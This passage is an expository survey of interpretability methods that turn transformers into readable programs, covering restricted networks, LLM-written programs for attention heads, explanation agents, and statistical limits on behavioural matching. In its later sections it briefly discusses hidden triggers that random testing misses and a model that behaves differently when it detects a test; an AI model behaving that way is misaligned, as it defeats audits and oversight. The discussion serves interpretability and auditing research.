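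Fewer rules don't necessarily make a program easier to understand. Friedman and colleagues had considered graded scores and expected them to make programs longer and more complex. With graded scores, a reader needs to know how a head ranks all the possible keys, rather than only which key it looks for, as in yes-or-no matching.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines a restricted transformer with the kind of formula fitting that MIPS uses. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number, which can be a decimal. Attention heads only move numbers between positions. Small MLPs, which usually take two numbers and return one, do all the arithmetic except for a final weighted sum that gives the answer.

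Annealing again turns blends into definite choices. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, each head comes to read from one position and each MLP from two variables. The prediction error drops before these choices become definite, so the network apparently learns what to compute before its wiring becomes fixed.

The translation into code has three stages:

1. **Heads.** A head may always read from the same distance back, or it may read the smallest or largest number in a recent window. Software checks each head's recorded attention against these two patterns.
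2. **MLPs.** A symbolic regression tool called PySR evolves formulas until one fits the recorded inputs and outputs of each MLP.
3. **Assembly.** The software starts from the weighted sum at the end and drops variables with very small weights. It replaces each remaining variable with its formula, then does the same for the variables in that formula, until only the inputs are left.

Working backwards leaves out anything that doesn't affect the answer. A few heads matched neither pattern, but on the benchmark tasks they were redundant or contributed almost nothing.

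One network computes the parity of the last two bits. If $x$ is the current bit and $p$ is the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17x + 0.17p$$

The raw code would puzzle most readers, but multiplying it out and rounding gives $x + p - 2xp$. This is 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ if both are 1.

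This translation is less exact than the one for Transformer Programs. Friedman and colleagues' code is the network in another notation, whereas PySR fits each formula to a sample of inputs, so the formula could be wrong on others. But a formula such as $x + p - 2xp$ is much shorter than a list of cases.

### How it compares with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 29 tasks. The extracted programs were always right on 20 of the 24 tasks that involve whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer did worst on simulating a particle in a magnetic field, where the extracted program was right 2% of the time.

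They describe the two methods as comparable, which seems fair for these tasks, but the selection favours both. It leaves out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operations can't express, including many that MIPS failed. Two of the 21 successes credited to MIPS, finding the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers, don't appear in Michaud and colleagues' own results.

The other five tasks, such as computing a moving average or the height of a falling object, involve decimals. MIPS can't handle these because it needs states that stand for whole numbers or bits. The Discrete Transformer's programs had typical errors of less than 0.01.

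When a task needs a running memory, the Discrete Transformer can read earlier answers. To find the parity of a whole string, it therefore only has to combine the last answer with the new bit. This and the short sequences, which were only ten steps long, help explain why it succeeded on a task where ordinary transformers generalise badly.

The restrictions limit what the network can compute. A small model failed to compute the parity of the last three bits when each MLP could take two inputs, but succeeded when each could take three. Counting over a whole string is harder still, because a head that reads from only one position can't average over all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer. To get a running average, they had to restore ordinary soft attention.

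Another problem is that extra capacity produces redundant code. A model with four layers, each with four heads and four MLPs, became a 78-line program just to add the last two numbers, because several components learned to do the same thing. A small penalty on the output weights reduced the program to 22 lines.

### What such networks are good for

In all of these methods, the code matches the network closely because someone chose or built the network to make that possible. The methods therefore reveal little about models that already exist. A restricted model trained on the same data as an existing one might solve the task in a different way, even if the two always gave the same answers.

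Zhang and colleagues produced a clear example of this on purpose. One of their tasks simulates a weight on a spring, and the network usually learned the rule

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $y_t$ is the answer. When they prevented the network from reading the last two answers, it learned a different rule:

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

The two rules are equivalent, because applying the first rule to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting the result gives the second. A program extracted from either network would predict the other network's answers perfectly but describe that network's steps wrongly.

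Zhang and colleagues also present the Discrete Transformer as a testbed for interpretability. Because researchers can choose the algorithm it learns, they could train two networks that give the same answers by different rules, then check whether an interpretability tool can tell them apart. Unlike models compiled with Tracr, these networks get their weights from training. But they still have no superposition, so a tool that succeeds on them could fail on a normal model.

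The more ambitious option is to use the restricted model instead of the ordinary one. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models from the start in high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards, and Friedman and colleagues say they share this motivation. If the restricted model is accurate enough, it can replace the black box, and an engineer can use an ordinary debugger to look for mistakes such as the counting program's missing label for 7.

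For small tasks, the loss of accuracy can be small or even zero, as it was for labelling names in news articles. But it was severe for some tasks with only 16 symbols, and nobody has trained anything like a modern language model under these restrictions. So replacing an ordinary transformer with a restricted one is realistic only for narrow tasks with short inputs, at least until training methods get much better at making discrete choices.

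## Having a language model write the program

Restricted networks can't help with language models that already exist. A newer approach for these models is to have another language model write the program. Simulated annealing changes a program at random, but a language model can look at examples of the target model's behaviour, guess what sort of rule explains them and write that rule in Python. Software then runs the program and scores it against the target model, so a bad guess does little harm.

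*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) calls this pattern "generate-and-check" and describes it as the dominant way of using language models to analyse and verify software. The language model proposes something formal, such as an invariant, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects it. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the verifier establishes correctness. With a trained network, the check is usually only a score on a sample of inputs, and a program can score highly for several reasons other than being a good explanation.

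### Logical formulas for neurons

An early version of the idea used a search instead of a language model. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that describe when a neuron is active, building them from a list of labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron in an image classifier, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They point out that this is a program synthesis problem, with the formula as the program and the neuron's activity as the examples.

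They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If the neuron is active on ten pixels, the formula is true on ten, and five pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33.

With 1,105 concepts, there are far too many formulas to try. Mu and Andreas therefore kept the ten best formulas at each step, extended each of them by one more concept, and kept the ten best results. (This is called beam search. It can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a slower-growing search that can't.)

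Longer formulas fit better. One neuron had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts showed that it responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17. Averaged over the layer, the IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with ten. That is still low, since two sets of equal size with that IoU share only about 18% of their members.

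Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its neurons followed crude rules. One was active when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second didn't, and it pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive. A formula that fits a neuron closely can therefore describe a bad shortcut instead of a good concept.

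The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas didn't validate whether their formulas accurately describe the network. Mu and Andreas did use the formulas to choose words and image patches that changed the network's predictions, which is some evidence of accuracy, but they never replaced a neuron with its formula.

### Working out a hidden function

Testing a language model's ability to infer programs is easier when the right answer is known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 hidden functions. Some do arithmetic, some edit strings, and some imitate a neuron that responds to a topic such as road transport. A language model can run each function on any inputs it chooses and then has to describe it. For the numeric and string functions, it also has to write Python code.

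GPT-4, the best model at the time, wrote code that passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. When it described the string functions in words instead, it scored 82%. The gap comes largely from the scoring, which was much stricter for code. To pass, the code had to give exactly the right string on ten test inputs. To test a description, another language model read it and chose which of three input–output pairs it fitted, so a vague description could still pass, and useless ones would score about 33%. Llama 2 scored 33% on this test and at most 1% on the code.

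One of GPT-4's failures shows this. The hidden function was close to 9.7 for small numbers and 0.7 for large ones, with a steep drop around 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but then wrote that the drop lay between −6 and 0. The description "high, then falling, then low" still sounds right, but anyone who runs the code can see the mistake, because it returns 0.7 at 3, where the true value is about 9.7.

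GPT-4 also failed to search widely enough. It tended to begin with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words, two of them relevant, its success rate on the topic functions rose from 56% to 89%. Current models are much better than GPT-4 at writing code, so these success rates are out of date, but poorly chosen inputs would mislead any model.

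### Programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, by Amiri Hayes, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas, applies the approach to real language models. Each program describes one attention head, and its job is to predict from the text alone which tokens the head reads from. The method has six steps:

1. Run the target model on short, simple stories and record each head's attention weights.
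2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that takes a text and returns a full table of attention weights.
4. Run the function, show Claude the texts on which it did best and worst, and ask once for a revision.
5. Keep the better version. Then pool the programs and, for every head, pick the program from the pool that fits it best.
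6. Run the target model with the program's table in place of the head's own weights.

They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. It cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

Some of the programs are very simple. A head that always reads from the first token needs only this:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
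    return A
```

Others use grammar. *ViewLLM* (Hayes, Andreas and Li), an earlier version of the project, includes a program that links each word to the words that depend on it in the sentence, such as a verb and its subject. The program finds these links by calling spaCy, a software library with a trained parser. It's short and easy to read because people already know what a subject is, but the hard part, parsing the sentence, happens inside another trained model. RASP has no operation that calls a trained parser, so a Python program and a RASP program of the same length can differ greatly in complexity.

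To compare a program's table $\hat{A}$ with the head's table $A$, Hayes and colleagues extend IoU from yes-or-no values to weights:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Take a text with two tokens and a head that can't look ahead. The first token can only read itself. Suppose the second gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself, while the program above gives everything to the first:

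$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the smaller value in each cell gives 1 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.6, and adding the larger gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. The IoU is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

Since every row adds up to 1, the score has a simple meaning. If a fraction $m$ of all the attention is in the wrong place, the IoU is $(1-m)/(1+m)$. In the example, 0.4 out of 2 is misplaced, so $m$ is 20%. These are the average scores when every head gets the best program in the pool:

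| Model | Average IoU | Misplaced attention for a head with that score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | 12% |

BERT did worst. Its heads can attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns. All four models have heads that no program describes well, and a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%.

### What the scores measure

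The scores beat three simple baselines: uniform attention, a random token in each row, and one random token for the whole text. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, the five-line program above, which would do well on the many GPT-2 heads that attend mainly to the first token. Without that program's score on every head, it's hard to tell how much the rest of the library adds.

A standard way to remove this effect is to ignore the start marker in attention patterns and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does. Scoring the programs this way would show whether they predict where a head attends when it isn't attending to the start marker.

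Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they have more heads, so each head has a narrower job. But more heads also mean more programs. If each model has its own pool, each GPT-2 head is matched to the best of 144 programs and each TinyLlama head to the best of 704. The best of 704 will tend to fit better even if the heads are no simpler. The trend also fits poorly with the paper's appendix, which describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate, in contrast to the close matches in GPT-2.

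The most surprising result of the pooling step was that, in many cases, the best program for a head was one Claude had written for another head. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to fit several heads, which is surely part of the explanation. It also means that Claude is in effect supplying a catalogue of plausible attention patterns, and the scoring finds the closest match for each head. That can still be useful, since "this head reads the previous token" is informative whichever head the program was written for. But including a head's own data in the prompt may matter less than one would expect, and a catalogue written by a linguist might do nearly as well. Nobody seems to have tried that comparison.

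### Swapping the programs into the model

A program that predicts attention weights could still miss the weights that matter. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the models with some heads' attention replaced by the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing attention in 25% of heads raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by as little as 16%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models could have attention replaced in 30–40% of their heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

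Programs that fit a head better, as measured by IoU, tended to raise perplexity less when they replaced it. Across pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between a better fit and a smaller rise was above 0.9 in every model. A cruder replacement that ignored the words performed very badly, raising TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000% with only 5% of heads replaced.

Deleting the heads is a more demanding comparison than the crude replacement, because forcing a head to read from the wrong place can do much more harm than removing it. Earlier research had found that many attention heads are unnecessary, so a model may do well with a program in place of a head simply because it didn't need the head. Hayes and colleagues suspect something similar, since some models answered more questions correctly after a few replacements, which they say may be akin to pruning.

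The order of replacement makes the first heads replaced more likely to be ones the model doesn't need. Heads that read mainly from the start of the text are the easiest to fit, so they are likely to be among the first replaced. In a model that can't look ahead, the first position can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, the vector there is always the same. A head that reads only from that position adds the same thing to the residual stream every time. This gives the later layers no information about the text, so the model may hardly need the head.

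A small loss at 25% is therefore weak evidence that the programs do what the heads do. One could get better evidence by finding the heads whose deletion hurts the model most, such as induction heads, replacing them with programs, and measuring how much of the lost performance the programs restore.

Even a perfect program would replace only part of a head, because it supplies only the attention weights, which determine where the head reads. The matrix $V$, which determines what the head carries over, and the MLPs are unchanged. In GPT-2's layout, $Q$ and $K$ hold a sixth of a layer's weights, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4% of the layers' weights. The vectors that these heads read also come from the original network.

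The program also starts from the text, whereas the head starts from the residual stream. A head in layer 10 may find the subject of a verb because earlier layers have already marked it. The program has to find the subject from scratch with a parser, so it can't follow the same steps as the head. At best, the program gives the same result as the head and all the layers below it combined.

*ViewLLM* also tried describing a head as a weighted mixture of several programs. This might suit heads that do more than one thing, which a single short program can't fit.

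### Describing a model from its answers alone

The attention method needs access to the model's internals. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project by Tey and Jiang, uses only the model's answers to questions, so the method also works on models that a company offers only as a service. Tey and Jiang aim only to match the model's behaviour.

The method was tested on 11 ordinary programs before real language models. One decides who wins at rock-paper-scissors, another turns marks into grades, and a third is FizzBuzz, which replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. The names and labels were disguised so that the model couldn't recognise the tasks.

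In one setting, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters sees 100 inputs with their outputs and has to write a function that reproduces the outputs. It learns by reinforcement learning: at each step, it writes eight programs, software runs them on the examples, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The programs it found were right on 91% of new inputs on average, compared with 64% at most before training.

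In the other setting, a model with 8 billion parameters chooses its own test inputs over up to five turns. Training raised its average from 28% to 61%.

The 91% was measured on the same 11 programs that the model trained on in the first setting, according to a table of settings at the end of the paper. The results table also gives the best score from any training step, which for some programs came as late as step 35, after the model had written 280 programs for that one target. The training is therefore a search for each program, much like annealing, and doesn't teach a skill that would carry over to new ones. The search is legitimate because the score still comes from inputs the model hadn't seen. But a fair comparison would give the untrained model 280 attempts and keep the best one, whereas Tey and Jiang compare the result with the untrained model alone.

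The second setting used 96 separate training programs, so the 61% measures generalisation. Tey and Jiang attribute the gap between 91% and 61% to the difficulty of choosing good inputs. That may be partly right, but the model and the training programs also changed.

Some of these scores are also easy to get. In the usual version of FizzBuzz, 8 of every 15 numbers are multiples of neither 3 nor 5 and stay unchanged, so a program that returns every number as it is would get about 53%. The second setting got 56%. For rock-paper-scissors, a program that always gives the same result would be right a third of the time.

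The grades were the hardest task for the first model, at 52%, and among the hardest for the second, at 45%. The programs usually had the right structure but put the boundaries in the wrong place, for example at 90 instead of 93. An ordinary binary search would do better here, because it halves the range with each query and finds a boundary between 0 and 100 in seven queries. A language model could propose the structure and leave the boundaries to binary search.

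### Two rules for Gemini

Tey and Jiang then applied the first setting to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, they gave Gemini a house's cost, size and distance from a school, and asked whether to recommend buying the house. The program they found outputs yes if the cost is under $150,000, the size is over 1,000 square feet and the distance is more than 0.2. Its output matched Gemini's answer on 87% of new cases.

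That figure means little unless we know how often Gemini answered no, which Tey and Jiang don't report. If it answered no for 87 houses out of 100, a program that always outputs no would also score 87%. The rule they found returns yes only if three conditions all hold, so it may well return no most of the time too. Tey and Jiang conclude that Gemini applies a rule with specific thresholds, but with 13 disagreements in 100 cases, many other thresholds would probably fit about as well. A few dozen queries that change only the price would show whether Gemini's answer changes at $150,000.

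In the other task, Gemini picked its favourite of two numbers. The program always returns the second number, and it matched Gemini's choice 72 times out of 100. This result is easier to compare with chance, because the program would be right about half the time if the order didn't affect Gemini's choice. A score of 72 is very unlikely to be luck, so Gemini seems to favour whichever number comes second. The other 28 choices presumably depended on the numbers themselves, which the program doesn't use.

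A language model may also answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any fixed program can match it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) addresses this problem while using a language model to write Python programs for the behaviour of people and other agents. It looks for a simple program without randomness, generates many candidates, and adds a noise model for actions the program doesn't predict.

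*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies mistakes in puzzles where the solver has to transform a grid of coloured cells. A language model receives a correct program for the puzzle and a wrong answer from a person or another language model, and has to edit a few lines so that the program gives that wrong answer. This is a promising way to describe errors, because most of the correct program stays the same and the edit shows what might have gone wrong. The project generated 93,855 programs for the human answers alone. The weakness is that each program has to reproduce only one answer, and different mistakes can lead to the same grid.

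### Agents that test their explanations

Language models can also write code to run experiments on a network's internals. The code then tests an explanation that is usually written in words.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that researchers had already explained. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but a simpler system that used a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well. Claude also seemed to have memorized the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues.

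The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This is a good reason to write explanations as code where possible, since anyone can run "read the previous token" on new text and score it, while a label in words can stay in the literature unchecked for years.

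Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid the memory problem by using 84 little-known circuits. Each comes from a RASP program that Tracr compiled. Further training then made the weights look more like those of ordinary networks without changing the circuit. The source program gives the correct role of each of the 163 components.

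The agent, HYVE, receives the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to look at the activations, proposes what the component does, then writes more code to test the proposal by changing those activations. If the test fails, it tries again, making at most three attempts.

One of the models computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". HYVE observed that the size of the first MLP's output depended on whether the current token was an "x", and proposed that the MLP detects x's. To test this, it copied the MLP's output from an "x" to another token and vice versa. The model's outputs changed as if the tokens had changed places, which the proposal predicts.

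Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models:

| Language model | Components with the right label | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Whole task described correctly | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

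High accuracy on the labels is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five labels and 72 of the 163 components share one, "mapper". Calling everything a mapper would score 44%. The totals also suggest that attention heads only have two of the labels and MLPs only have the other three. If so, giving every head and MLP the most common label for its type would score 64% without any experiments. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

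The three stronger models' initial proposals nearly always followed from HYVE's observations, but testing them was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4.

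They also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model and no prescribed stages. On 31 of the circuits, it described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HYVE did. It changed the network's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the five examples without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

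Finally, Khan and colleagues gave HYVE a circuit from an ordinary language model, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions right and two partly right, and six of GPT-5.4's right and three partly right. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a component whose activity only correlated with the answer for one that produced it. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the compiled circuits, so success on them may not predict success on a trained network.

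## When a matching program explains the model

Claude Code described some circuits correctly from five examples, without looking at the network. So a program can match a model's outputs even if its author knows nothing about how the model works. To get from "this program matches the model" to "this program explains the model" takes an argument with four premises:

1. The program agrees with the target model on the tested inputs.
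2. It therefore agrees on inputs that nobody tested.
3. Agreement in behaviour is enough for the purpose.
4. A person can understand the program.

A copy of the network's own weights fully meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth. A program that always answers "no" is easy to understand, and it nearly meets the first criterion if the model rarely answers "yes".

### Agreement on the tested inputs

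Anyone can check whether the program agrees with the model by running both on the same inputs. But "agrees" usually means "mostly agrees, by some measure". For Huang and colleagues' match accuracy, for instance, it means that the program and the model make the same top choices on at least 90% of inputs.

Sharkey and colleagues cite research on circuits that closely matched a model's average performance on a task but matched it poorly on individual inputs. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.5 on the other half, while a circuit does the reverse. Both average 0.7, but they differ by 0.4 on every input.

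The remedy is to compare the program's output with the model's on each input, and to report what a trivial program would score. With those precautions, this premise is the easiest of the four to establish.

### From tested inputs to untested ones

Suppose a program and a model agree on $n$ inputs drawn at random. If their true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, one can rule out any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

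$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication: if it has not occurred in 300 operations, the risk could still be as high as 1%. Likewise, 300 tests without a disagreement show only that the program and the model disagree on less than about 1% of such inputs.

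The rule assumes that someone chose the program before running the tests. A search that tries millions of programs and keeps one that fits may well keep a bad one that passed by luck. A program that disagrees with the model on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $n$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are $2^b$ programs of $b$ bits, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the number of tests must be at least

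$$n \ge \frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a disagreement rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, this gives:

| Program | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Chosen before the tests | 300 |
| 200 bits, chosen after seeing the results | 14,200 |
| 2,000 bits, chosen after seeing the results | 138,900 |
| Contains a learned 100 × 100 matrix of 32-bit numbers | 22 million |

Two hundred bits is about 25 characters of plain text, or 46 steps each chosen from 20 operations. The last row shows that a learned matrix takes many bits to specify even if it takes up only one line.

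*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) says this kind of bound partly justifies Occam's razor, because short programs need fewer tests. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* objects that the result doesn't depend on simplicity. The objection seems right, since the derivation only needs a list of at most $2^b$ candidates drawn up in advance, and every program on that list could be very long. The bound depends on how many programs the search could have chosen, so adding operations to the language after seeing the results invalidates the count.

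In practice, testing the chosen program on fresh inputs brings the number needed back down to 300. If the program fails, the revised version needs fresh inputs too, and allowing for up to ten attempts raises the number to about 530 per attempt. This is easy for a small transformer that anyone can run. The larger numbers matter when the data are fixed, for example if all that remains of a model is a log of its answers.

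Both formulas apply only when the tests found no disagreements. Most of the programs in earlier sections disagree with their models on some inputs, so their scores need an ordinary confidence interval instead.

### Rare triggers and shifted inputs

Both bounds limit how often the program and the model disagree on inputs like the tested ones, but not which inputs they disagree on or how much those inputs matter.

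Suppose a model counts letters correctly unless the string contains "zebra". A random string of 50 letters has 46 places where the word could start, so about one string in 258,000 contains it. The chance that 14,200 random tests all miss it is 95%. The bound is still correct, because the program and the model disagree on far fewer than 1% of random strings, but anyone who knows the word can cause a disagreement by putting it in the string.

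More random testing doesn't help much if the trigger is rare enough. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the sample will almost always contain no cases of either. Such events still matter. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies deploy language models at such a scale that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in use.

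Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the cost of such a gap for programs that describe games, not networks. Language models wrote the rules of a game as code, and software accepted the code if it reproduced every move in a sample of random games. One game had a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. If a rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, a sample of $N$ games misses it with probability

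$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r$ at 2.5%, a sample of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time. When a search program planned moves using code without the rule, the code was right on at least 98% of the positions that came up. But a player that planned with such code scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the full rules.

In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to show the problem, a faulty function passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. A directed search for errors also found it after examining 17 positions. For transformers, this suggests drawing some tests from real use and searching for counterexamples as well as sampling. But neither method is likely to find a carefully hidden trigger.

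A match can also break down when the inputs change. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified the internal representations of transformers trained on bracket languages and code completion, for example by clustering similar ones, and compared the simplified models with the originals. They agreed well on inputs like the training data but less well on inputs that differed systematically from it. In some cases only the original generalised, and in others the simplified model generalised better.

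If people know in advance which inputs matter, they can test the program on those and don't need it to match the network on arbitrary ones. Otherwise, they need some other reason to expect agreement, and the best one is that the network gets its answers by the same steps as the program. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, proposes testing this by changing the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. Giving the copying model "a" instead of "c" after the COPY marker is such a test, because it separates "find the same letter" from "look three places back".

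### Same outputs, different steps

The behavioural match between a program $p$ and a model $M$ is the probability that they give the same output on an input from some stated distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,p(x) = M(x)\,]$$

For a matching program to be mechanistically faithful, its intermediate results must also correspond to something inside the network, and changing that part of the network must affect the output as the program predicts.

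Two ways of sorting the list [3, 1, 2, 1] show the difference:

| | Selection sort | Counting sort |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Repeatedly take out the smallest number left | Count each number, then write it out that many times |
| Partway through | Output so far: [1, 1]. Still to sort: [3, 2] | Two 1s, one 2 and one 3. No output yet |
| Result | [1, 1, 2, 3] | [1, 1, 2, 3] |

Only an experiment on the network's internals could show which one the network uses. If it stores how many 2s there are, a researcher could change that count from one to zero and see whether the output becomes [1, 1, 3]. A network that uses selection sort has no such count to change.

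*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, tells such methods apart without describing them. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They tested how well a linear transformation could turn one model's internal vectors into another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

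They got a similar result for trained language models that complete the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Average similarity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

A network may have more than one correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit can have several interpretations, and that several algorithms can pass the usual causal tests on the same network. These tests can therefore rule out some descriptions, but they don't show that a description that passes is the only correct one. This is less worrying if all the descriptions that pass make the same predictions about whatever someone wants to do with the model.

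### What different purposes require

| Purpose | What the program needs |
|---|---|
| Auditing a decision rule | Behavioural match on the cases the audit covers |
| Predicting behaviour on familiar kinds of input | Behavioural match on a random sample of them |
| Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input | Some mechanistic faithfulness, or a proof |
| Editing the model | Mechanistic faithfulness, and knowledge of which components carry out each step |

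Someone auditing a lending model might want to know whether it rejects everyone below a certain income. The order of the model's internal steps makes no difference to the applicants, so a program that matches its decisions is enough, provided that the tests include plenty of applicants near the cut-off. But if the model might behave differently when it detects a test, the tested inputs don't represent real use, and the auditor has good reason to look inside.

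Editing the model is the most demanding use of a matching program. Suppose an engineer wants a sorting network to drop duplicates. In counting sort, this only requires reducing every count above one to one. If the network uses selection sort instead, an engineer relying on a counting-sort program would look for counts that don't exist. Even a faithful program doesn't help with editing unless the engineer knows which weights correspond to each line.

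### Agreement at every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns mechanistic faithfulness into conditions that software can test. These conditions draw on abstract interpretation, the theory behind static analysis tools that track ranges instead of exact values.

Their method splits the network and the program into the same number of steps and uses two translations. An abstraction function, $\alpha$, turns the network's activations into the symbols that the program uses. A concretisation function, $\gamma$, turns the program's symbols back into activations. Four axioms then require agreement on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

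| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run both from the start up to some step. Does the network's state, once translated, equal the program's? |
| Component equivalence | Start one step of the program from the network's translated state. Does it produce the network's next state? |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program up to some step, translate its state into activations and let the network finish. Is the answer unchanged? |
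| Component replaceability | Replace only one step of the network with the program's version. Is the answer unchanged? |

Testing each step separately isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole program is wrong on every input. The tests that run from the start would catch this.

Many evaluations use only some of these conditions. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, for example, Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with programs, which tests something close to replaceability. A program can easily pass this test if the model hardly needs the head it replaces.

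### A transformer that checks logical formulas

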